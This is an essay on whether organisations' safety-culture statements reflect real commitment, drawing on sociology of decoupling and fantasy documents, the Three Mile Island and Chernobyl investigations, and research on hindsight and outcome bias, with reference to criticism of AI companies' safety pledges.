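# Corporate safety-culture statements: genuine commitment or public relations?

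## What safety culture means, and the skeptics' argument

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading in Anthropic's shares began, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the AI developer of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories agree on little else, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), and include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Their accusation concerns one company, but it raises an older and wider question about how much outsiders should conclude from an organisation's own account of its safety priorities. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, hospitals and social media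 companies have all given such accounts, which range from slogans to published frameworks with conditions attached. The most common claim in them is that the organisation has a strong safety culture.

### The definition and its demands

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, in which it put most of the blame on the reactor's operators. The group left the term's meaning open, and the term spread without an agreed definition. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

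By that definition, an organisation that neglects safety has no safety culture. A neutral definition, more useful outside nuclear power, is the shared priorities and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims, such as output, cost or a launch date. Every organisation then has a safety culture, good or bad, and outsiders learn most about it from such conflicts.

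The advisory group asked more of managers than of workers. Workers should ask before a task what could go wrong, stop and think when something unexpected happens, follow the procedure even when a quicker method exists, and report what they find. Senior management should issue a written policy under which safety can override production and project schedules. It should also pay for enough experienced staff that nobody has to work in undue haste, set up a unit that scrutinises safety and reports at a senior level, and bring in people from outside the chain of command to review how the work goes. Managers should not tie rewards to output alone.

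The group asked managers to treat mistakes mainly as something to learn from, and to encourage people to report their own. It said managers should still discipline repeated failings and gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches staff to conceal errors. It admitted that this balance was delicate. Safety specialists call this kind of policy a just culture.

The group began its introduction by claiming that, acts of God aside, every problem at a nuclear plant originates in some way in human error. Read alone, that claim could be used to blame individuals. But the group went on to extend responsibility to those who design, build and regulate plants, and it said the key to workers' attitudes was their working environment, which managers create.

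The IAEA panel also predicted that everyone in the industry would answer, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of more than a hundred questions for organisations to ask themselves. These include whether staff can give examples that show what the safety policy means, whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety, and how often production demands interrupt training. The panel still called the policy statement the "primary indication" of commitment at corporate level, provided that staff understand and use it. On this view, an assessor of an organisation's safety culture starts with the statement and then looks for what it has changed.

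### Two questions that "genuine or PR" runs together

Whether a safety statement is genuine or public relations depends on both whether the speakers mean it and whether the organisation acts on it. Either can be true without the other, which gives four combinations. Three of the examples below come from *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which examines disasters in older industries for lessons about AI.

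- The speakers mean it and the organisation acts on it. The US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to assure the quality of work on submarine hulls, and has since lost only one submarine in an accident, the *Scorpion*, after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul.
- The speakers mean it and the organisation's practice does not follow. The developers of a model for allocating care to high-risk patients worried explicitly about bias, yet they let past spending stand in for illness, and so the model underestimated the needs of Black patients, who spend less on care for the same conditions.
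- The speakers do not mean it and the organisation acts on it anyway. To invent a case, a landlord who cares only about liability puts up No Smoking signs and enforces them, because the state could otherwise close the building.
- The speakers do not mean it and the organisation does not act on it. Silicon Valley Bank may be an example: its risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model.

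The last case needs the word "may" because the bank's conduct is on record but its risk staff's state of mind is not. They could have convinced themselves that the new assumptions were right. Sincerity is hard to establish even in principle, because a company's statement represents many people who may not all believe it. A chief executive can sincerely believe in a policy that a product manager with a deadline doesn't take seriously.

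Conduct is easier to study than intent. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. On the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could use only what the companies had disclosed, so a company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero. The scores also don't show whether the executives who made the commitments meant them.

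### How sincere people produce empty policies

Sincere speakers with an empty policy may sound like an odd combination. Sociologists have described at least two ways in which it comes about.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt some formal structures to help coordinate work and others to look proper to those they depend on, such as courts, investors, governments and their own staff. Safety is one of the paper's examples. Once a society expects safety rules, departments and programmes, an organisation needs them to avoid a charge of negligence, and it needs its No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement".

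These structures cause problems in practice because general rules fit particular situations badly, following them costs money, and rules from different sources contradict one another. An organisation could refuse the rules, but it would lose support. It could cut itself off from outsiders, but they would soon become disillusioned. It could admit that its structure does not suit its work, or promise reform, but either would concede that its present arrangements are not legitimate. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations instead separate their formal policies from what their people do day to day, which is called decoupling. Management states goals vaguely and leaves the work to professionals whose work it does not observe. Inspection becomes a ceremony, because a thorough one would record the mismatch between policy and practice. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith,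 and outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies go along with this.

This account does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", and noted that people who believe in their organisation often work informally behind the scenes to make things work. They took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. Their paper is theoretical, takes many of its illustrations from schools and hospitals, and applies best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Buyers cannot inspect an education the way they can inspect a car. Protection against rare disasters seems closer to education, because a plant can go ten years without an explosion through either care or luck.

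Decoupling requires a policy that people could follow if they tried. *Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, examines plans that nobody could follow, including plans to evacuate Long Island after a reactor meltdown, deliver the mail after a nuclear war, and clean up an enormous oil spill. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents". Officials and experts write them without relevant experience and use them to persuade an audience that the danger is under control.

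The idea grew out of the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. Clarke went to Alaska to study the response, and later told the story in the University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. The oil industry there had claimed that it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons (200,000 barrels). The planners' calculation for 4,000 barrels assumed that weathering and evaporation would remove 400, skimmers would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. The other 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. Only 100 barrels, or 2.5%, would escape. Skimmers and shore crews together would have recovered 62.5% of the oil. Clarke was willing to call 20% a success, and knew of no spill on open water where anyone had achieved it. The planners had applied assumptions that hold for small spills in fairly sheltered water, with little change,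 to a huge one.

The manoeuvre is common. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) described electric utilities that modelled their plans for a nuclear accident on their plans for storms and floods, which they handle routinely. This makes an unknown danger look like a familiar, acceptable risk. Guillén also stressed that fantasy documents come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, not from executives alone, so the people who insist on seeing a plan can help create a fantasy. Disasters generate more of these documents. Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that "lessons learned" reports often serve to prove that somebody in authority has done something.

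Organisations that write such plans may believe them. Clarke accused the oil companies and governments of "a huge charade" but added that "they may well believe in it". Clarke and Perrow, who studied the abandoned Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, likewise wrote that organisations use plans to justify risky systems "to themselves and to others". It is less clear whether belief makes matters better or worse. Guillén complained that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents change nothing and saying that they add to the danger, because people who trust the plan grow less watchful. Guillén suspected the latter. The evidence is a dozen or so case studies, which cannot show how common such documents are. Clarke also described disasters that realistic planning had made less severe.

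### The skeptics' argument

The skeptics' case against corporate safety statements turns up in pieces, in open letters, journalism and research on accidents. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Safety statements cost little to make, and they bring benefits to the organisation that makes them.
2. In earlier hazardous industries, organisations that made such statements often did not act on them.
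3. When accidents followed, those organisations blamed individuals.
4. AI companies face similar incentives, with weaker outside checks.

The opening premise is partly supported by Meyer and Rowan, who argued that the right vocabulary attracts money and staff and protects an organisation from having its conduct questioned. A company leading a new field may also help write the standard by which others will judge it. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's public language, argued that the words a leading developer chooses help to define what counts as responsible practice and whose expertise matters. Talk of safety can also backfire. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argued that airlines had learned that voicing fears about themselves is worse than silence. This suggests that the premise applies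 more to assurances ("we put safety first") than to warnings ("what we are building could be catastrophic"), and AI companies issue both.

Skeptics can draw on the record of earlier industries. Kroll and colleagues described organisations that carry out risk management activities as an end in themselves, whether or not they reduce risk. They also found a habit of blaming individuals. Early factory owners and machine designers attributed injuries to workers' misuse of the machines, and the car industry long attributed crashes to reckless drivers. Such explanations blame operator error, the mistake of the person nearest to the accident. The alternative is to look for organisational failure, which can lie in design, staffing, training, incentives, ignored warnings or management decisions. Blaming the operator protects the company's safety statement, because the company can say that its rules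 were sound and the operator broke them, and so leave its account of itself unchanged.

Skeptics extend the argument from those industries to AI by comparing the pressures on companies. Kroll and colleagues listed rapid product cycles in the name of an "AI race", internal rewards for releases and growth, safety reviewers who cannot veto a launch, and providers who disclaim responsibility for harms that result from their products. They dismiss the idea that AI threatens human existence, while the organisers of the November statement fear that it does, so people with either view can be skeptical of the companies' statements.

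The advisory group's model of nuclear safety includes an outside regulator with legal powers, adequate funds and access to the plant. In AI, governments have relied much more on self-regulation, through commitments that companies may drop without penalty. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) calls the remedies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 "relatively toothless" and finds no sign that the company was holding back its own models. Anthropic's defenders can point out that Amodei had also called for government regulation and for outside evaluators to have continuing access to the leading companies' models and training.

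Skeptics draw two conclusions from the four premises. The weak one is that a safety statement deserves little weight on its own. The strong one is that the companies' statements are insincere.

The weak conclusion requires little more than the claim that statements are easy to make and useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of companies with a real commitment to safety publish a safety statement, and that 90% of companies without one do the same. If an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be of either kind, reading its statement should raise the probability of real commitment from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Only a statement that companies without a real commitment would seldom make could change the estimate much. This is why economists and biologists are interested in costly signals, which are acts that are worthwhile only for those who mean them.

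Because nearly every company makes safety-culture statements, making one is no better evidence of bad faith than of good faith. To support the stronger conclusion that a statement was insincere, a skeptic has to show that practice departed from it and that the people who made it knew or did not care. Decoupling and fantasy documents are competing explanations for such a departure.

Critics of AI companies do not always make clear whether they are alleging deception or an honest failure. Legum's word "smokescreen" suggests deliberate concealment. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the November statement, uses the word "disconnect", which could describe either. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, whom Constantin quoted, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which describes sincere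 belief rather than pretence.

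## How the blame shifted from operators to design and management at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The skeptics' claim that organisations blame individuals for accidents can be checked against two nuclear accidents with unusually full records. Early explanations of the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 centred on the people in the control room. Later investigators put much more weight on design, training and management, though they did not completely clear the operators in either case. Both disputes depend on what the operators could see and what they had learned to do about it.

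### A stuck valve and a misleading light

In a reactor like those at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core, which holds the nuclear fuel, to steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. The high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. Steam cools the fuel far less well than water does, and the fuel goes on producing heat long after the chain reaction stops. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, regulates the pressure. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve on the tank opens.

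At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor had a malfunction that John Kemeny, who led the presidential inquiry into the accident, called "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). The steam generators lost their normal water supply. The reactor's own water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close again, but it stuck open and water kept escaping from the reactor.

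The operators thought the valve had shut. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a chronology published by a local watchdog group, a light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, not whether the valve had closed. Two more lights showed that closed valves were keeping emergency water out of the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of these lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

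The operators then made the decisive mistake of throttling the emergency pumps, which had begun to inject water into the reactor at high pressure. They did this because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and their training had taught them to keep it within limits. A pressuriser full of water has no steam cushion left to regulate pressure. A high level normally also means that the reactor has plenty of water, but that morning the pressure had fallen so low that water was boiling inside the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through the open valve. The level gauge was probably accurate, according to an article in *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, but it measured only the water in the pressuriser, not the water around the fuel.

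Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The inquiry found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps running.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Operators at another plant had made the same mistake eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactor systems at both plants. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, lost the water supply to a steam generator, and its relief valve stuck open. The crew saw a high level in the pressuriser, concluded that the reactor was recovering and turned off the high-pressure injection.

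Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood what had nearly happened. Joseph Kelly asked for clearer guidance to customers in a memo of 1 November 1977. His colleague Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, sent a memo to its licensing manager on 9 February 1978. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), he explained that the water had been partly steam when the crew stopped the pumps. For 20 to 30 minutes the reactor kept losing water while the pressuriser showed a high level. Then the level collapsed, and the crew had to restart the injection. Dunn thought it lucky that the reactor had been running at very low power with nearly fresh fuel. At full power, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel perhaps damaged.

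Dunn did not blame the crew. He wrote that "we have not supplied sufficient information to reactor operators", and he proposed a rule under which they could stop high-pressure injection in only two situations:

- The separate low-pressure pumps had been delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and had done so steadily for about ten minutes.
- The reactor's pressure had returned to normal, and the water leaving the core was no hotter than normal.

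Under the rule, a high water level in the pressuriser would no longer have been enough reason to throttle the pumps. At Three Mile Island the pressure was well below normal when the operators throttled the pumps, so they would have had to leave them on.

The instruction never reached the operators. In August 1978 Donald Hallman, another manager at Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether Dunn's rule could cause trouble by filling the reactor system completely with water, and no one had settled the question when the accident happened. In *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, a memo for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, Denton noted that by July 1979 newspapers were reporting that the company's analyses of Davis-Besse had contained information operators needed. That autumn the NRC began investigating whether the company had broken the federal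 rule on reporting safety defects, as it described in *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*.

### What the presidential commission made of the operators' error

President Carter appointed Kemeny's twelve-member commission two weeks after the accident. By the time it reported, in October 1979, other investigators had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* accepted the facts behind that conclusion. It said the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators, or their supervisors, had kept the emergency cooling on, and it called their actions the major factor that made the accident serious. But the commission rejected operator error as the fundamental cause because it wanted to know why trained people had acted as they did.

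The design of the control room at Three Mile Island partly explained the operators' mistakes. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were where they could not see them. The instruments showed the reactor's temperature and pressure, but none showed directly that this combination was turning its water to steam. The written procedures were so confusing that operators could read them as instructions to do the wrong thing.

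Operator training was worse. The utility was legally responsible for it but lacked the expertise, so it contracted parts of it out to Babcock & Wilcox, whose instructors did not know exactly which procedures the plant used. The company's simulator, a mock control panel, had not been programmed to reproduce conditions like those of the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that operators were unprepared for two independent failures at once because the NRC licensed plants by studying the consequences of single failures. The utility tended to treat passing the NRC's exam as proof that an operator was well trained.

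Engineers had focused on the sudden break of a huge pipe, in which automatic equipment has to respond because people are too slow. They assumed that a plant able to survive that could survive anything smaller, but small leaks develop slowly and leave more to the operators. The Kemeny Commission also found that after years without evidence of injury to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction, and that the industry had come to equate following regulations with safety. These people seem to have been sincere, and their confidence helps explain why Dunn's warning was not pursued.

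The *Physics Today* article argued that falling pressure at a steady temperature should have clearly alerted the operators to a leak, yet they did not realise their mistake for more than four hours. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse in 1977, defended them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. A better-prepared crew would probably have recognised the leak. But two crews at different plants misread the same gauge in the same way, and the most likely explanation is something they had in common, such as their training. The commission concluded that, given all these deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

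### The test at Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which blocks of graphite slow down neutrons so that they can split more uranium. Water flows past the fuel to cool it and boils on the way. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so when more of it turns to steam, the chain reaction can speed up, which makes more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. Other effects outweighed this feedback at full power, but not below about a fifth of full power.

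Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods that absorb neutrons, lowering them to slow it and raising them to speed it up. Xenon, a fission product that builds up after a reactor's power falls, also absorbs neutrons, so operators had to pull rods out to keep the reaction going.

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth unit began to shut it down for maintenance. During the shutdown they planned to test whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. Electrical engineers had conceived the test, and nobody seems to have thought it affected the reactor's safety. At 2 p.m. the staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. According to a timeline in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI), the unit then stayed at half power until about 11 p.m. because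 the grid needed its output.

As the staff lowered the power again, it fell to 30 megawatts of heat. Full power was 3,200, and the test plan called for 700 to 1,000. By 1:00 a.m. they had raised it to 200 and held it there by pulling out most of the control rods, and they went ahead with the test. They cut the steam to the turbine at 1:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later the shift foreman ordered someone to press the emergency shutdown button, which sends all the rods into the core. The rods started down but stopped partway. At about 1:24 witnesses outside saw two explosions.

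### The account given in Vienna

More than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986 to hear Valery Legasov, a leading Soviet scientist, present the Soviet explanation of the Chernobyl accident. The delegation's working paper, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), describes the accident minute by minute as a series of choices by staff who broke rules, switched off protection and carried on when they should have stopped. Its sources included the institute that designed the reactor and the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the reactor.

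The paper did list the possibility of a positive void coefficient among the reactor's shortcomings. But it described the control rods simply as "solid absorber rods" and stated that in an emergency they went in fast enough to offset any surge.

In the week after the meeting, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote its own report, which introduced the term "safety culture". That report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" in combination with features of the reactor that amplified them. The group praised the Soviet presentation as frank and open, but warned that its own findings were provisional and that it would be surprised if they proved right in every detail.

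In July 1987 a Soviet court convicted six men from the Chernobyl plant. It sentenced the director, the chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, to ten years each. Dyatlov had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room on the night of the accident.

### The flaw in the control rods

The Vienna account left out a flaw that could make the emergency shutdown speed up the reaction, at least for the first few seconds.

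1. Beneath the absorbing section of nearly every rod hung a length of graphite. When operators raised the absorber, the graphite kept water out of the space it had left. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, so this increased the difference that moving the rod made.
2. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, which was 7 metres high. That left 1.25 metres of water below the graphite and 1.25 metres above it.
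3. When someone pressed the shutdown button, the rod moved down, and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. The lower part of the core lost an absorber of neutrons before the rod's own absorbing section could get there, and the reaction there sped up.
4. With a few rods this would hardly have mattered. That night almost all of them were up, and a band of xenon in the middle of the core had left the upper and lower halves running almost independently, so the lower half could surge by itself.
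5. The surge boiled more water, and the positive void coefficient made it larger still.

The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully, which was too slow to overtake a surge of this kind.

Soviet engineers had been warned about both weaknesses. An accident at the Leningrad plant in November 1975 had shown that local feedback of the kind described above could damage the reactor. According to Dyatlov, a commission recommended in 1976 that the designers lower the void coefficient, change the rods and install a faster shutdown system. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod effect. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised design changes, but made none, and the plants did not adopt the procedural precautions he had suggested. Engineers widely believed that the effect would matter only in conditions that would never occur. Dyatlov wrote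 that a new rod design was ready by December 1984.

Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later chaired the Soviet regulator's inquiry, told NEI that some people had worked out the cause within weeks. In May and June 1986 the Kurchatov Institute reviewed thirteen possible explanations and found that only the combination of the rods and the void effect fitted. The same institute then prepared the report for Vienna. Meanwhile, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had privately concluded that the designers had made crude errors. Steinberg said he still did not know why the world heard a different explanation, and could only assume that the ministry responsible for the reactor had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

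### What the 1992 report withdrew and what it kept

Work abroad and inside the Soviet Union undermined the account that blamed the operators. Analysts abroad, using data released in Vienna, found that steam alone could not easily explain the power surge. They looked for another cause and settled on the control rods, whose effect Soviet experts acknowledged at a conference in 1987. Inside the Soviet Union, Steinberg persuaded the nuclear regulator to reopen the case in 1989. The Kurchatov Institute and the design institute refused to give him the reactor's recorded data, but he found copies among the evidence from the criminal case, which the Soviet Supreme Court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive.

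Steinberg belonged to the operating side of the industry and might have wanted to spread the blame. But he said that a second Soviet report, which the managers of the two institutes themselves signed, reached the same main conclusions. The advisory group printed both reports as annexes to its revision, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. There it re-examined the rule violations it had accepted in 1986.

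| What the 1986 report held against the staff | What the 1992 report found |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade. | No such rule existed, though one should have. The claim rested on oral statements by Soviet experts. |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling. | The rules allowed this with the chief engineer's approval, which they had. It did not affect the accident. |
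| They blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines. | Normal procedures required this at low power. The shutdown would probably not have saved the reactor. |
| They disabled the shutdown linked to water level in the steam drums. | The rules allowed this, and in any case one level of protection stayed in force. |
| They ran too many pumps too hard. | No document forbade running all eight, but the flow through some of them did exceed the limits. |
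| They let the power fall to 30 megawatts by mistake. | Recent reports suggested no operator error as such. |
| They kept too few rods in the core. | They did break this rule, but its importance lay in reasons that nobody had explained to them. |

The last of these violations was the most serious. The rules required control capacity equivalent to at least fifteen rods to stay in the core, and the Soviet reconstruction put the figure just before the test at six to eight. The operators understood the minimum as a way to keep power evenly spread and did not know that going below it made the void coefficient more dangerous. They also could not easily check the current figure, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took ten to fifteen minutes each time. The computer had also become unreliable during the test.

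The advisory group wrote that its 1986 report would "certainly" have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the features of the rods. The group said it was reprehensible that people had known of the flaw for so long without removing it. In 1986 it had found safety culture lacking mainly among those who ran the plant, but it now found the same problem throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, built, operated and regulated reactors.

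But the group did not retract INSAG-1, and it still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. They left the emergency cooling disconnected while the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours for reasons unrelated to the test, which the group saw as a sign that they took protection lightly. They also pulled the rods so far out that an emergency shutdown would have been too slow even if the rods had been sound. These criticisms hold even if the operators did not know about the flaw.

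### Dyatlov's objection

Dyatlov was released from prison in October 1990 because of ill health; he had received a large dose of radiation and burns to about a third of his body in the accident. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for NEI, Dyatlov (1995) argued that the advisory group had conceded too little. His main point was that the emergency system had blown up the reactor. The group had been unsure what started the power surge, but had written that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor" in it. Dyatlov, who had been in the control room, replied that the staff pressed the shutdown button calmly because the work was finished, and that there was no surge before then. Steinberg agreed that alarms came only after the staff pressed the button, whereas the 1986 Soviet account had claimed that rising power prompted the shutdown.

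Dyatlov also estimated how much the operators had added to the danger. They had let the control capacity fall from the permitted fifteen rods to eight, so they had "7 rods on their conscience". Published calculations suggested that 25 rods changed the void effect by 0.5 percentage points, so seven rods would change it by 7/25 × 0.5, or 0.14 points. The void effect built into the reactor was 2.5 to 3 per cent. On these figures, the staff added about a twentieth to a danger that the designers had created. However, the calculation does not include the other consequence of pulling the rods out, which was to leave them where they could not quickly slow the reaction.

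Dyatlov's reply on the test conditions is weaker. He explained that he had picked 700 megawatts himself, for a safety-valve check that the programme was also expected to include, and that after the power fell he chose 200 because it was enough and the rules allowed it. This answers the charge that the staff were struggling to reach a level that safety required, but not the charge that they changed the test without a review. He had his own reputation to defend, but he was right that no operator could have compensated for an error in the rods that the designers had never explained to the staff.

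### Who gave the first account, and how long it lasted

The first full explanation of the Chernobyl accident came from the Soviet government, whose own institutes had designed the reactor and held the data. If the design was at fault, the institutes would share the blame and the country would have to answer for every other RBMK reactor it was running. The advisory group later admitted that it had found the Soviet account plausible and had not tried to develop an alternative. INSAG-7 came out more than six years after INSAG-1, and Steinberg thought the public still remembered the first version because few people outside the industry read the second.

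At Three Mile Island, it took seven months to correct the first account, which blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission did not name the investigators who had reached that conclusion, so it is harder to say who had an interest in it. The utility, Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator all stood to gain from it, since the commission later found fault with each of them. The commission was set up from outside the industry within weeks of the accident, and it could read Babcock & Wilcox's internal memos. The contrast with Chernobyl suggests that access to documents mattered more than good faith. However, two accidents are too few to establish how often first accounts mislead, and these two are famous partly because investigators revised the story.

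The cases also differ in what the organisations knew. At Three Mile Island, a warning circulated in an office and nobody made sure it was acted on, but the commission's findings don't imply that anyone lied. If Steinberg is right about what the Kurchatov Institute had concluded by June 1986, people there knew that the Vienna account left out the main cause. In both countries, though, the most damaging evidence predated the accident. Dunn wrote his memo thirteen months before Three Mile Island, and staff at Ignalina found the rod effect three years before Chernobyl.

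## Why the person nearest the accident gets the blame

Investigators start with the harm and work backwards, so they usually come to an operator first. Designers, trainers and managers made their decisions months or years earlier, often in another building. At Three Mile Island, operators throttled the pumps during the accident, while Dunn's warning was in a supplier's files.

Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators have to choose where to stop. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that they tend to stop at a familiar explanation with a known cure. An operator's mistake usually meets both conditions, and it gives them somebody to punish. Retraining or dismissing one person also costs far less than rebuilding a control room. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, in which case the operator seems to be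 the only thing that failed.

### Judging a decision after its outcome is known

Investigators judge an operator's decisions knowing an outcome that the operator could not yet see. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how this knowledge affects people's judgement in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first of three experiments, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the real one. This sentence was false for three of the four groups.

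Fischhoff ran this design six times. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than people who had read no ending did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Readers who believed the British had won found the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" much more relevant than readers who believed the British had lost.

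Fischhoff's other two experiments are closer to what an accident investigator does when asking what the operator should have foreseen. In one, he asked people who had read an ending to answer as if they had not, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In the other, he asked people who had read an ending to guess what other students had answered without it, and the average effect was 8.7 points.

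Hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome seems. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, looked for a separate effect on how good a decision seems when its risks are known. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said the outcome should not have counted, but those seven had shown the bias too.

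Professionals also judge care by its outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 when it was changed to temporary. The effect may depend on how debatable the care was. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors, mostly in emergency medicine, rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a case the researchers had designed to show excellent care.

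The evidence for outcome bias has held up better than the evidence for hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful one with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect. The database's entry on Baron and Hershey, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists one attempt, which succeeded. That attempt, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer and colleagues, 2023), repeated the first experiment with 692 people.

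Baron and Hershey pointed out that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. The students in their study had all the relevant information, which real investigators often lack.

These biases also cannot by themselves explain why the operator gets the blame. They should make everyone connected with an accident look worse, including the managers who let Dunn's memo stall. A warning looks clear after the disaster, but those managers read the memo beforehand. Hindsight makes whoever the investigator is examining seem more at fault, and investigators examine the operator first.

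In a recent survey, *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three invented hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient. The average rating of staff responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 out of 5 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The share of the public choosing a punitive recommendation rose from 25% to 34%, and the share of safety experts from about 15% to 24%, though there were only 41 experts.

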